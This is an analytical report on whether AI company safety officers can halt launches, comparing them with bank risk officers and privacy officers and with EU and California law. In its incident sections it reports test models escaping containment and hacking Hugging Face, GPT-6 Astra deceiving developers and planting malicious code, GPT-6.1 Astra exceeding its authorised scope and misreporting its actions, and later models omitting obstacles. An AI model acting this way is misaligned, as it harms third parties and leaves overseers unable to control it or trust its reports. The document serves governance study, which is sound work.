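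Anthropic also disclosed that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated monitors' warnings about an environment as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Even at a company with an attentive chief executive and a strong safety officer, staff several levels below can dismiss a warning before either of them hears of it.

Anthropic does not say who decided to restrict Mythos Preview or who ordered the freeze. It also continued to use powerful models internally. Mowshowitz explains that the company's August Risk Report described one model, reserved for internal use, as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a later model in the Mythos line. Keeping a model from customers prevents them from misusing it, but the model could still misbehave on the company's own systems.

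A restriction can also come from outside the company. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. If the request had stayed secret, a staggered launch would have looked like a decision by OpenAI's safety staff.

### The Hugging Face incident

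OpenAI's most serious failure happened during testing rather than a release. In July 2026, models that the company was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had not been monitoring the models because it had underestimated what they could do.

OpenAI staff had missed the early signs for weeks, but according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they discovered one escape from the test environment and cleaned up the affected system. Two days later the models escaped again, and nobody noticed. OpenAI shut them down only after the attack on Hugging Face.

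The authority to stop testing would have mattered most after that first escape. Some people at the company then knew that the models could get out, and testing evidently continued or soon resumed. OpenAI does not seem to have said who decided to keep testing, whether anyone proposed a longer halt, or whether the people responsible for preparedness learned of the escape.

The company had been using weaker safeguards for its own use of models than for its public products. It later tested the public safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the incident.

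### The summer pauses

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it immediately paused research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. It also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks.

Meanwhile, a second concern arose over Astra, OpenAI's next major model. On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's framework required the slowdown, as Axios explains in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay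 spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run on 18 August. It restarted the run ten days later, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. OpenAI wrote that the stricter standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for lost revenue or time.

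It is not clear who ordered any of this. Pachocki and Mia Glaese, the vice-president in charge of research and safety, explained the changes to reporters, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios reported that Altman defended the changes on social media, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety. OpenAI can evidently pause without a Head of Preparedness if its senior leaders want to, since it apparently had none during its largest known pause. Dylan Scandinaro had already left the post by then.

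Those leaders had several reasons to want a pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. Pachocki was among them. Staff pressure like this can change a company's decisions even when no individual has a veto, though in this case it depended on an unusually alarming summer.

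Anthropic's behaviour in August shows how little outsiders can infer from public statements. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had also suspended cyber evaluations of unreleased models after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The two statements may be consistent, since most of Anthropic's work continued, but the first gave readers no reason to expect the second.

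Anthropic didn't say which officer decided on its pause either. Kaplan and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both signed the open letter, so they probably agreed that caution was needed. The pause is therefore not evidence of what happens when the Responsible Scaling Officer wants to stop and the chief executive does not.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". His point also applies to authority, because staff who ask for another pause cannot count on getting one if the decision depends on their leaders' judgement at the time.

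### Releasing a model at the Critical level

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and in the same announcement said its safeguards were good enough for release. By then the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. The designation did not lead to a ban or a long public debate.

OpenAI published some of its evidence. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra did not try in any.

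At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, a change in launch strategy that Fortune (2026) linked to the July incident. OpenAI also added monitoring that could halt a task if the model seemed to be doing something unauthorised. It warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI therefore accepted a safeguard that would inconvenience paying customers.

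OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra within days. Demand was so high that by 11 September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). At about the same time, Altman told staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. A company loses less by delaying a release when it lacks the computing power to serve more customers, so it can have both commercial and safety reasons to go slowly.

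Outside evidence soon complicated the case for the release. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. For instance, it invented identities to deceive developers and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it described as real. These findings show that a perfect score on one test of restraint is weak evidence of restraint in general, though they do not prove OpenAI's results wrong, because the tests differ.

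OpenAI has not published the Safety Advisory Group's advice on the release, so the public record might look the same even if the group had asked for another month.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was too deceptive, and it went beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

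*More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor in evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two problems make each other worse, because a user can correct an agent that admits to overstepping but may never find out if the agent hides it.

Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the concerns came from OpenAI's researchers. Jain gave the company's reasons, but OpenAI has not said whether she made the decision. She may have recommended it to Altman, who may have agreed at once or after an argument, or Altman may have reached the same conclusion himself. On the same day, OpenAI published the guidelines that would let the head of safety veto a training run, but they do not cover releases.

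The decision hurt OpenAI commercially. The company held its annual developer conference the next day without the new model, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, was not persuaded that the announcement was just publicity, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. He expected some people to dismiss it that way, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. The timing may have helped OpenAI, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the following day and faced growing pressure to answer for misuse of their models.

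Jackson's main objection is that a private company should not decide alone whether to release a model, because its competitors have a strong incentive to launch when it holds back. He wants governments to assess models before release.

OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for future versions while it worked on the failings. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. If that model replaced GPT-6.1, the cancellation delayed OpenAI by roughly a month. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work.

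That last result is uncomfortably similar to one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Failing to mention a missing file is less serious than concealing an unauthorised action, and OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent that greatly reduce the omissions. But OpenAI does not seem to have published the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet, so outsiders cannot check whether GPT-6.2 met it.

### The cases side by side

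The second column contains facts that a company or a named official has confirmed. The third contains claims that rest on anonymous sources.

| Case | Documented | Anonymous | Did safety staff prevail over leaders who disagreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI launched on schedule and admitted that the launch was stressful | About a week of tests; party invitations sent first; too persuasive on later analysis | No, if they asked for more time |
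| Shorter tests, April 2025 | Heidecke defended the pace | Less than a week for some testers of o3 | No; the head of safety systems supported the schedule |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers had doubts; OpenAI launched anyway and withdrew the update | None | No |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Stricter safeguards as a precaution | None | No known disagreement |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Three days of training discarded; access limited to partners | None | No known disagreement |
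| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | OpenAI was not monitoring the models | None | No known objection before the attack |
| OpenAI's summer pause, 2026 | Two weeks without some reinforcement learning; largest run restarted on 28 August | None | No known disagreement; Altman defended the pause |
| Anthropic's summer pause, 2026 | Higher-risk training environments stopped for several weeks | None | No known disagreement |
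| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Released at the Critical level with restrictions | None | Unknown; the internal advice is not public |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Cancelled after poor alignment results | None | Unknown; Altman's first reaction is not public |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Released with similar alignment scores to GPT-6 Astra | None | Unknown |
| Anthropic's release pause, November 2026 | Amodei announced it | None | No known disagreement |

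The anonymous claims all concern 2024 and 2025, when employees told reporters about launches they thought had gone too fast. In 2026, the companies themselves announced most of the pauses. The change partly reflects more cautious behaviour, but each kind of source has a bias. Unhappy employees are more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a journalist, and a company preparing for a stock market listing would rather publicise a careful decision than a careless one.

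### What a cancelled launch can prove

When a company announces that a model did not meet its standards, the announcement doesn't show whether the head of safety had the power to veto the launch. The same announcement could come from a company where the chief executive cancelled the launch after the head of safety reported bad test results, or from one where the chief executive ordered the launch but the head of safety refused to approve it and the rules allowed no override.

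The cancellation of GPT-6.1 could mean either that company leaders accepted a warning or that the person who gave it had the authority to impose a stop. The same is true of the summer pauses, though Altman's public support makes the first explanation more likely. A stop that the chief executive supports proves that the company can stop and that its leaders heeded a warning, but not that the person who gave the warning could have imposed the stop.

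The lack of a public veto is not strong evidence that officers are powerless, either. An officer with a secure right to refuse would seldom need to use it, because product managers would learn not to schedule launches the officer would block. Disagreements can also end privately, with a later launch date or an extra safeguard. Anthropic's April freeze affected every team that builds its training environments, yet the company seems to have first described it publicly at the end of August. A disagreement between two executives would be much easier to keep private.

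On the five-level scale, the record supports level 2. Staff raised concerns, leaders listened, and in several cases leaders made large sacrifices in response. These staff had much more influence than the ethics teams whose advice managers could ignore. Some officers may have stronger powers in practice, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has them on paper, but no published case required more than a persuasive recommendation. OpenAI also does not seem to have published a case of its on-call teams using their right to pause a run after an unresolved alert.

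Even a clear legal right can fail in practice. The OpenAI board had the right to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, but he returned as CEO within days. Although the dispute was not about holding back a particular model, anyone at OpenAI thinking of refusing him a launch will remember the outcome.

Better evidence would have to come from records, made before a decision, showing that the chief executive wanted to launch, the officer refused, and the refusal held. Companies are unlikely to publish such records in full, but OpenAI could publish how many of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations its leadership rejects each year, without naming the models. A count of zero could mean either that the leaders always listen or that the group never recommends anything unwelcome. A few rejections, published with reasons, would be more informative.

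## What chief risk officers and privacy officers show

Preparedness roles are too new and too few for anyone to measure what they achieve, but banks and privacy departments have a longer record. Banks were appointing chief risk officers (CROs) by the 1990s, and researchers have since compared hundreds of banks with strong, weak or no risk officers. A CRO's job is close to that of a head of preparedness. A CRO oversees risk across the whole bank, from bad loans to trading losses, and sometimes has to tell colleagues that a profitable plan is too dangerous.

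### Why banks appointed risk officers

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) found that 40% of a sample of 72 large American bank holding companies had a chief risk officer in 1994, and that all of them had one by 2008, the year the financial crisis peaked. The paper defined the role broadly, counting chief credit or compliance officers with duties across the whole bank.

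No law required companies to appoint chief risk officers at the time. Kim Pernell, a sociologist at the University of Toronto, attributes much of the role's spread to new federal rules that followed the corporate scandals of the early 2000s. Chief executives promoted their risk experts to show that they were complying and took risk seriously. The experts had reason to welcome this, since they had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s. They had responded by presenting themselves as able to raise profits as well as prevent losses.

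After the financial crisis, the post of chief risk officer (CRO) became more prestigious. Treasury & Risk's *Bank Risk Officers Earn Big Bucks* (2011) describes a company that planned to have a future chief executive serve as CRO first, as training. Jay Lorsch, a governance scholar at Harvard Business School, called the new enthusiasm for the role "kind of like a fad".

A job title can therefore spread because it reassures regulators and investors, whether or not it reduces risk. If every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, having one cannot explain why some banks lost much more than others.

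### Strong and weak risk officers in the 2008 crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli looked instead at how strong each bank's risk management was. They built an index from six facts in the banks' public filings:

- whether the bank had a CRO
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
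- whether that committee met more often than average

The main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Between 1995 and 2010, a one standard deviation increase in the index was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the method. For a bank with the mean tail risk of 4.7%, that would be a fall to roughly 4.1% to 4.4%. Banks with a higher index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008.

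These differences are modest, and stronger risk management may not have caused them. A cautious bank might both avoid risky assets and pay its CRO well. To test this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The bank's own appetite for risk should not have influenced what those other banks did. The predicted index was still associated with lower tail risk. They concluded that changing attitudes to risk could not be the whole explanation, but thought it very difficult to separate the effect of those attitudes from that of risk management.

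They also examined whether the officer or the board mattered more. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with an active, financially experienced board committee, while the CRO's relative pay was associated mainly with higher profits. When they followed each bank over time, neither component was significantly linked to tail risk by itself, although the full index was. This suggests that a well-paid officer needs a competent board, which supports the case for bringing preparedness findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

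The banks with the highest tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it more than the others did. This is a reason to doubt that AI companies will learn from an accident.

### Seven officers who reported to the board

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) studied reporting lines directly. Its first comparison covered 372 American banks, 49 of which had a chief risk officer on the executive board, and found that having one there made no significant difference to share returns during the crisis.

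They then examined 85 mostly larger banks that disclosed more about their structure. Shares in these banks lost an average of 26% between July 2007 and December 2008. After allowing for size, capital and other differences, share returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose CRO reported to the board, and about 28 points lower at banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither reporting line.

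The gap of roughly 50 points is weaker evidence than it looks for letting safety officers report to the board. The CRO reported to the board at only seven of the 85 banks and to the chief executive at only six, so one or two unusual banks in either group could account for much of the difference. Aebi and colleagues also could not rule out that better-run banks chose better reporting lines, and they measured shareholder returns, which are only an indirect measure of safety.

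Still, their explanation is sensible. A chief executive who wants growth and a CRO who wants to limit risk have conflicting goals, and a CRO who reports to the chief executive usually loses. They recommended putting the two at the same level, ideally with both reporting to the board. They acknowledged that such a bank might earn less in good years. An AI company's board would also have to accept lower earnings every time it backed a delay.

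Among the 85 banks, having a risk committee was associated with worse returns, while frequent committee meetings were associated with better ones. Every bank Ellul and Yerramilli studied had some form of risk management, and they likewise found that how a bank set it up mattered.

### When a risk officer increases risk

Pernell, Frank Dobbin and a third sociologist studied the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that those with a CRO held more of the riskiest derivatives, such as credit derivatives, but no more of the safer, traditional kinds. JPMorgan, for instance, promoted a CRO in 2002, and its credit derivatives had grown more than twentyfold by 2008.

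*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) gives two explanations. CROs aimed to maximise returns for a given level of risk, and the new derivatives seemed to help them do so. Trading-desk managers also policed themselves less once someone else was in charge of risk, an effect the researchers call "organizational licensing".

Both could happen at an AI company. A head of preparedness whose bonus and shares depend on successful launches might come to see the job as finding a way to release each model. Engineers might worry less about a dangerous capability because they assume the preparedness team will catch it. However, according to the University of Toronto's account of the research, many Canadian banks also appointed CROs before the crisis and had much less trouble with derivatives. Pernell suggests that their CROs may have had different aims or that chief executives and investors restrained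 them.

The study and Ellul and Yerramilli's paper address different questions, so their apparently conflicting findings can both be true. Appointing a CRO may encourage a bank to take on complicated risks, while a strong risk function may limit the worst losses. Ellul and Yerramilli found no significant link between the strength of a bank's risk management before the crisis and its derivatives trading during it.

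### What happened when the law required the role

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed in response to the crisis, wrote the role into American law. By deadlines in 2015, banks with at least $10 billion in assets needed a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a CRO. The CRO had to have experience of evaluating risk and report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, 2019). FINMA's *Circular 2017/01 Corporate Governance Banks* (2017), which applies to Swiss banks, also covers removal. The board appoints and removes the CRO, so the chief executive cannot simply replace one who objects.

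The American law created something close to an experiment by forcing some banks to adopt structures they had chosen not to have. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared these banks with others that already complied when the law passed. In the later version of their work, covering 2005 to 2018, they ran 120 statistical tests. The required structure was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the tests, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant difference in the rest, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). The evidence is weaker for CROs than for committees, because too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold for the researchers to run one of the two kinds of test on CROs.

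One explanation is that other parts of risk management matter more. Another, which Drexel LeBow's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* also offers, is that the banks that could benefit had a CRO or committee before the law. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) supports the second explanation. Banks that had set up a risk committee voluntarily showed lower risk, particularly if its members had expertise, while banks forced by law to create one did not become safer. In interviews, the researchers also found that committees did challenge management, but that tasks required by regulators left them less time to do so.

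If the same is true of AI companies, a rule requiring each to name a head of preparedness would have the least effect at the companies that most need one. The voluntary roles at OpenAI and Anthropic may look more effective than compulsory roles would, partly because those companies already wanted to do some of the work.

A bank can have both a chief risk officer and a risk committee and still make large mistakes. JPMorgan had both in 2012 when a flawed strategy at its London investment office lost about $6 billion, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012). This single loss does not show that they were useless, since the bank might have lost more without them.

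### Silicon Valley Bank's empty post

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had more than $200 billion in assets, so the law required it to have a CRO. Its CRO, Laura Izurieta, gave up the post in April 2022, and the bank did not appoint her successor, Kim Olson, until late December. During those eight months the Federal Reserve raised interest rates from below 0.5% to above 4%, which sharply reduced the value of the long-term bonds SVB owned. In March 2023 depositors rushed to withdraw their money and the bank failed.

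The vacancy probably did not cause the failure. SVB had bought most of the bonds while it still had a CRO. The bank's risk committee also remained in place, and Wishnick reports in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* that the committee tolerated breaches of important internal limits and approved transactions that increased the bank's exposure to rising rates. But the vacancy left SVB without the executive who should have pressed the committee hardest, in the year when that mattered most. The failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion.

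The post had been empty despite a legal requirement to fill it. OpenAI, which was under no such requirement, left its preparedness post empty for slightly longer in 2025 and early 2026.

A company can also fill the post in name only. American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* reports that when JPMorgan's CRO retired before the financial crisis, chief executive Jamie Dimon took over the role until the bank found a replacement. The article described him as doing fine, and a capable chief executive may well manage risk better than a weak CRO. But while he held both jobs, the bank had no separate risk officer whose job was to disagree with him.

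Wishnick thinks American regulators missed a larger opportunity to curb risk-taking by banks. Shareholders gain when a bank's risks succeed, but the public bears part of the loss when the bank collapses, so shareholders want more risk than is good for society. The Federal Reserve could have told risk committees to put the bank's safety first and linked directors' pay to it, but it did neither. A preparedness role has the same problem if its holder must judge a model's danger to the public for a company that profits from releasing it.

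### How privacy officers gained influence

The evidence on privacy officers is more encouraging, although it comes from interviews. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed American chief privacy officers whom peers had identified as leaders. They told Solove that they later extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom, and also spoke to engineers, regulators and other privacy specialists. They conducted almost 100 interviews in all.

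Mulligan and Bamberger found in *The Modern Privacy Function* that privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States. This surprised them because the two countries regulate privacy so differently. But both left companies some uncertainty about what the law required. France and Spain had more detailed rules, and companies there tended to set up compliance procedures without building privacy into their products, according to the publisher's summary of *Privacy on the Ground* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2024).

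A vague law can give a privacy officer more authority because companies can't satisfy it with a checklist. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices without defining each one in advance, and state laws made companies tell customers when their data had leaked. Managers needed someone who could predict what regulators and customers would accept, so they had a reason to consult the privacy officer while they were still designing a product.

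AI safety frameworks are vague too. OpenAI's rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk leaves room for expert judgement. But an uncertain standard strengthened American privacy officers because the FTC might later disagree with the company. If no outsider can punish a wrong answer, uncertainty mostly helps the chief executive, who can choose the more convenient interpretation.

The American officers interviewed were leaders in their field, so their experience shows what the role can become but is weak evidence about the average company. Many were also describing their own importance. The five countries differ in many ways besides their laws, so it is hard to know how much of the pattern came from the law. The officers' influence may not last either. *The Chief Privacy Officer's New Priorities*, a report by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart, says that some organisations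 are now scaling back their traditional privacy functions.

### A safety officer the company cannot punish

European law protects one kind of privacy officer much more than any AI company protects its preparedness staff. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required public authorities, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. Article 38 sets out the officer's position:

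- The employer may not give the officer instructions on how to carry out the role's tasks.
- The employer may not dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them.
- The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.
- The employer must provide the necessary resources and involve the officer in good time.
- The officer may have other duties, but not ones that create a conflict of interest.

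The privacy officer advises the company, monitors its compliance and deals with the regulator, but has no veto, so the company can go ahead against the officer's advice. That puts the officer at level 2 on the five-level scale, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. But if the company still expects a high risk to people's data after taking precautions, it must consult the regulator before it starts processing the data, so an officer's warning can lead to outside scrutiny.

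The protection from dismissal has had some effect in court. The German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer in 2018, less than six months after appointing her, saying it was restructuring and outsourcing the work. German law is stricter than the GDPR and allows such a dismissal only for a serious reason. In 2022 the European Court of Justice accepted this rule, provided that it did not undermine the GDPR's aims, and Germany's highest labour court then held the dismissal invalid. The GDPR alone might not have protected her, because the company did not say it was punishing her for her work. An AI company could give the same explanation for reassigning a head of preparedness, and outsiders would find it just as hard to disprove.

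In a 2023 case about X-FAB Dresden, the court held that a data protection officer may not also have a job that involves deciding why and how the company processes personal data, because that would be a conflict of interest. If AI companies followed an equivalent rule, Anthropic probably could not let its chief science officer serve as Responsible Scaling Officer.

The widest evidence is a survey with more than 17,000 responses, reported in January 2024 by the European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators. Most officers said that they received no instructions on how to do the job and that their organisations generally followed their advice. The regulators also found that some officers had too few resources, conflicting duties or no regular access to top management. The answers come mostly from officers and employers themselves, who may not tell a regulator that they are breaking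 the law. Even so, the results suggest that legal protection secures officers' independence more easily than resources or access to top management.

### When a new title changes nothing

A company can have a well-protected officer and still make the same decisions as before. Sociologists call this decoupling, the term Ali and colleagues used for the gap between AI ethics policies and practice. John Meyer and Brian Rowan developed the idea in a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*, which argued that organisations adopt the departments, titles and procedures outsiders expect because these bring legitimacy, even if they don't help with daily work. If a new structure gets in the way of that work, managers can keep both by avoiding close inspection of what the structure achieves.

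Conditions at AI companies favor decoupling, in which a company creates a formal role that has little effect on its decisions. Governments, customers and future employees can see whether a company has a safety officer, but they can rarely see whether that officer changed a release. Ellul and Yerramilli considered the same possibility at banks, which might appoint risk managers "without giving them any real powers".

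Research on workplace diversity shows that appointing someone can nevertheless make a difference. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They combined employers' annual workforce reports with a survey of when each had introduced its diversity measures, to track changes in the shares of white women, Black women and Black men in management.

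Diversity training did little, and mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when employers made someone responsible for progress, through a staff post, a committee or a formal plan with goals. Training also worked better at these workplaces. Employers who appoint someone may already be more committed to change, so the study does not fully isolate the effect of the appointment, but it gives good reason to doubt that all such posts are merely symbolic.

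Dobbin and his colleagues found that diversity staff advanced their cause, but that CROs were associated with more of the risk they were supposed to control. A likely reason is that the two roles had different responsibilities. Anyone could count the women and Black men in management each year. CROs were aiming for the best return for a given level of risk, and a dangerous portfolio could look successful by that standard for years.

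### How far the comparison goes

A preparedness role is more like the CRO's job in this respect. It succeeds when no catastrophe happens, but a careless company can also go for years without one. Banks at least have a daily share price and regular figures on bad loans. AI companies have test scores, but the same staff often design the tests and interpret the results. Mikes describes some bank risk departments that devote themselves to measurement and others that distrust it and give senior managers scenarios and expert opinions about new dangers. The second approach is probably better for judging threats that have never occurred.

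Banks also answer to established regulators, who can demand records, fine a bank or restrict its business. AI companies are only beginning to face comparable legal duties. Without such a regulator, a preparedness officer cannot make the argument that helped privacy officers most, which is that ignoring them could be expensive.

Researchers needed dozens or hundreds of banks and a worldwide crisis to detect fairly small effects, and they still disagree about them. A dozen AI companies are too few for that kind of study, and waiting for a catastrophe to supply the data would defeat the purpose of the role. The banking results are a reason to doubt that a title is enough, but they can't be used to estimate how much safer a particular reporting line would make an AI company.

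The small number of frontier AI companies also weakens their preparedness officers. A CRO who resigns over a reckless strategy can look for work at many other banks. A preparedness specialist may hesitate to become known for blocking launches, because there are only a handful of possible employers at the frontier and some are run by people who know each other well.

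## Legal and commercial pressure for and against a common role

None of the main AI laws in Europe, California or New York requires a company to appoint a head of preparedness or gives a safety officer the right to stop a release. The European rules come closest to requiring the role. They call for companies to assign the work to particular people, fund it, and preferably keep one of those people away from research and product development. California and New York mostly ask companies to describe how they govern themselves.

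### The European Union: four assigned functions

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning roughly that a model is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, commits signatories to "clearly define responsibilities" for these risks at every level of the organisation. It divides the work into four functions and suggests who should hold each:

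1. Oversight of the whole process goes to a board committee or another independent body.
2. Ownership, which means managing the risk and responding to serious incidents, goes to the executives who run research or products.
3. Support and monitoring, including the risk assessments, goes to at least one other executive. The Code's examples are a Chief Risk Officer and a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework".
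4. Assurance, which means telling the board whether the process is adequate, goes to someone such as the head of internal audit.

A signatory must assign all four functions but has some freedom in choosing who gets them. If it follows the Code's suggestions, as appropriate for its risks, the measure is "presumed to be fulfilled". A company with a different arrangement would have to convince the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, that it fulfills the measure. The Code therefore recommends an officer but doesn't require one, and the officer's title doesn't matter.

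The Code suggests putting an executive in charge of monitoring, which is the job closest to a preparedness role. This person "must not also be responsible for the Signatory's core business activities" that may create the risk, such as research and product development. Jared Kaplan, presumably still Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, is also its chief science officer, so he would probably not qualify. Mia Glaese would not qualify at OpenAI, because she runs both research and safety. Saachi Jain doesn't run a research department, but she works for Glaese, and the Code expects the role to go to a member of the body that sets the company's strategy and manages it day to day.

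OpenAI could answer that its Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the Code. The subsidiary's directors could nominally hold the functions while the people who train and launch the models work in California. The Code's effect will depend on whether the AI Office accepts such an arrangement.

The Code is more specific about resources than most company frameworks. Signatories promise that their management will oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to everyone with an assigned responsibility. The resources must be "appropriate" to the risk, but the Code sets no minimum. OpenAI's Superalignment team was promised a 20% share of computing power and didn't get it, so a minimum may matter less than a regulator who can ask what the team received.

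The Code is less specific about release. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the commitments includes one on deciding whether to proceed with a model's development, sale or use after determining whether its risks are acceptable, but it doesn't specify who decides. Giving the monitoring executive a veto would fit this commitment, and so would letting the head of product decide after hearing that executive's assessment.

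The AI Office doesn't approve launches in advance. A company must give it access to an almost unredacted report on a model by the time the model goes on the market, though the office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. Signatories must also record the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. No company has published a case in which the safety executive refused a launch that the chief executive wanted, but these records might reveal one.

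Companies don't have to sign the Code of Practice. They may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and signing does not conclusively prove compliance. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. The AI Act's duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later, with powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

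### California: a description that becomes binding

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, covers "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or started to, and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, two of which concern authority:

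- "Reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy"
- "Instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes"

This duty only requires a description, so a company could satisfy it by describing an officer, a committee or the role of its legal department. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the regime "foundational but limited" and asks whether rules centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk.

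A company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. If a company's framework gave a safety officer a veto, overruling the officer would break the law. The company would also have to publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with its reasons, so it couldn't remove the veto without disclosing it.

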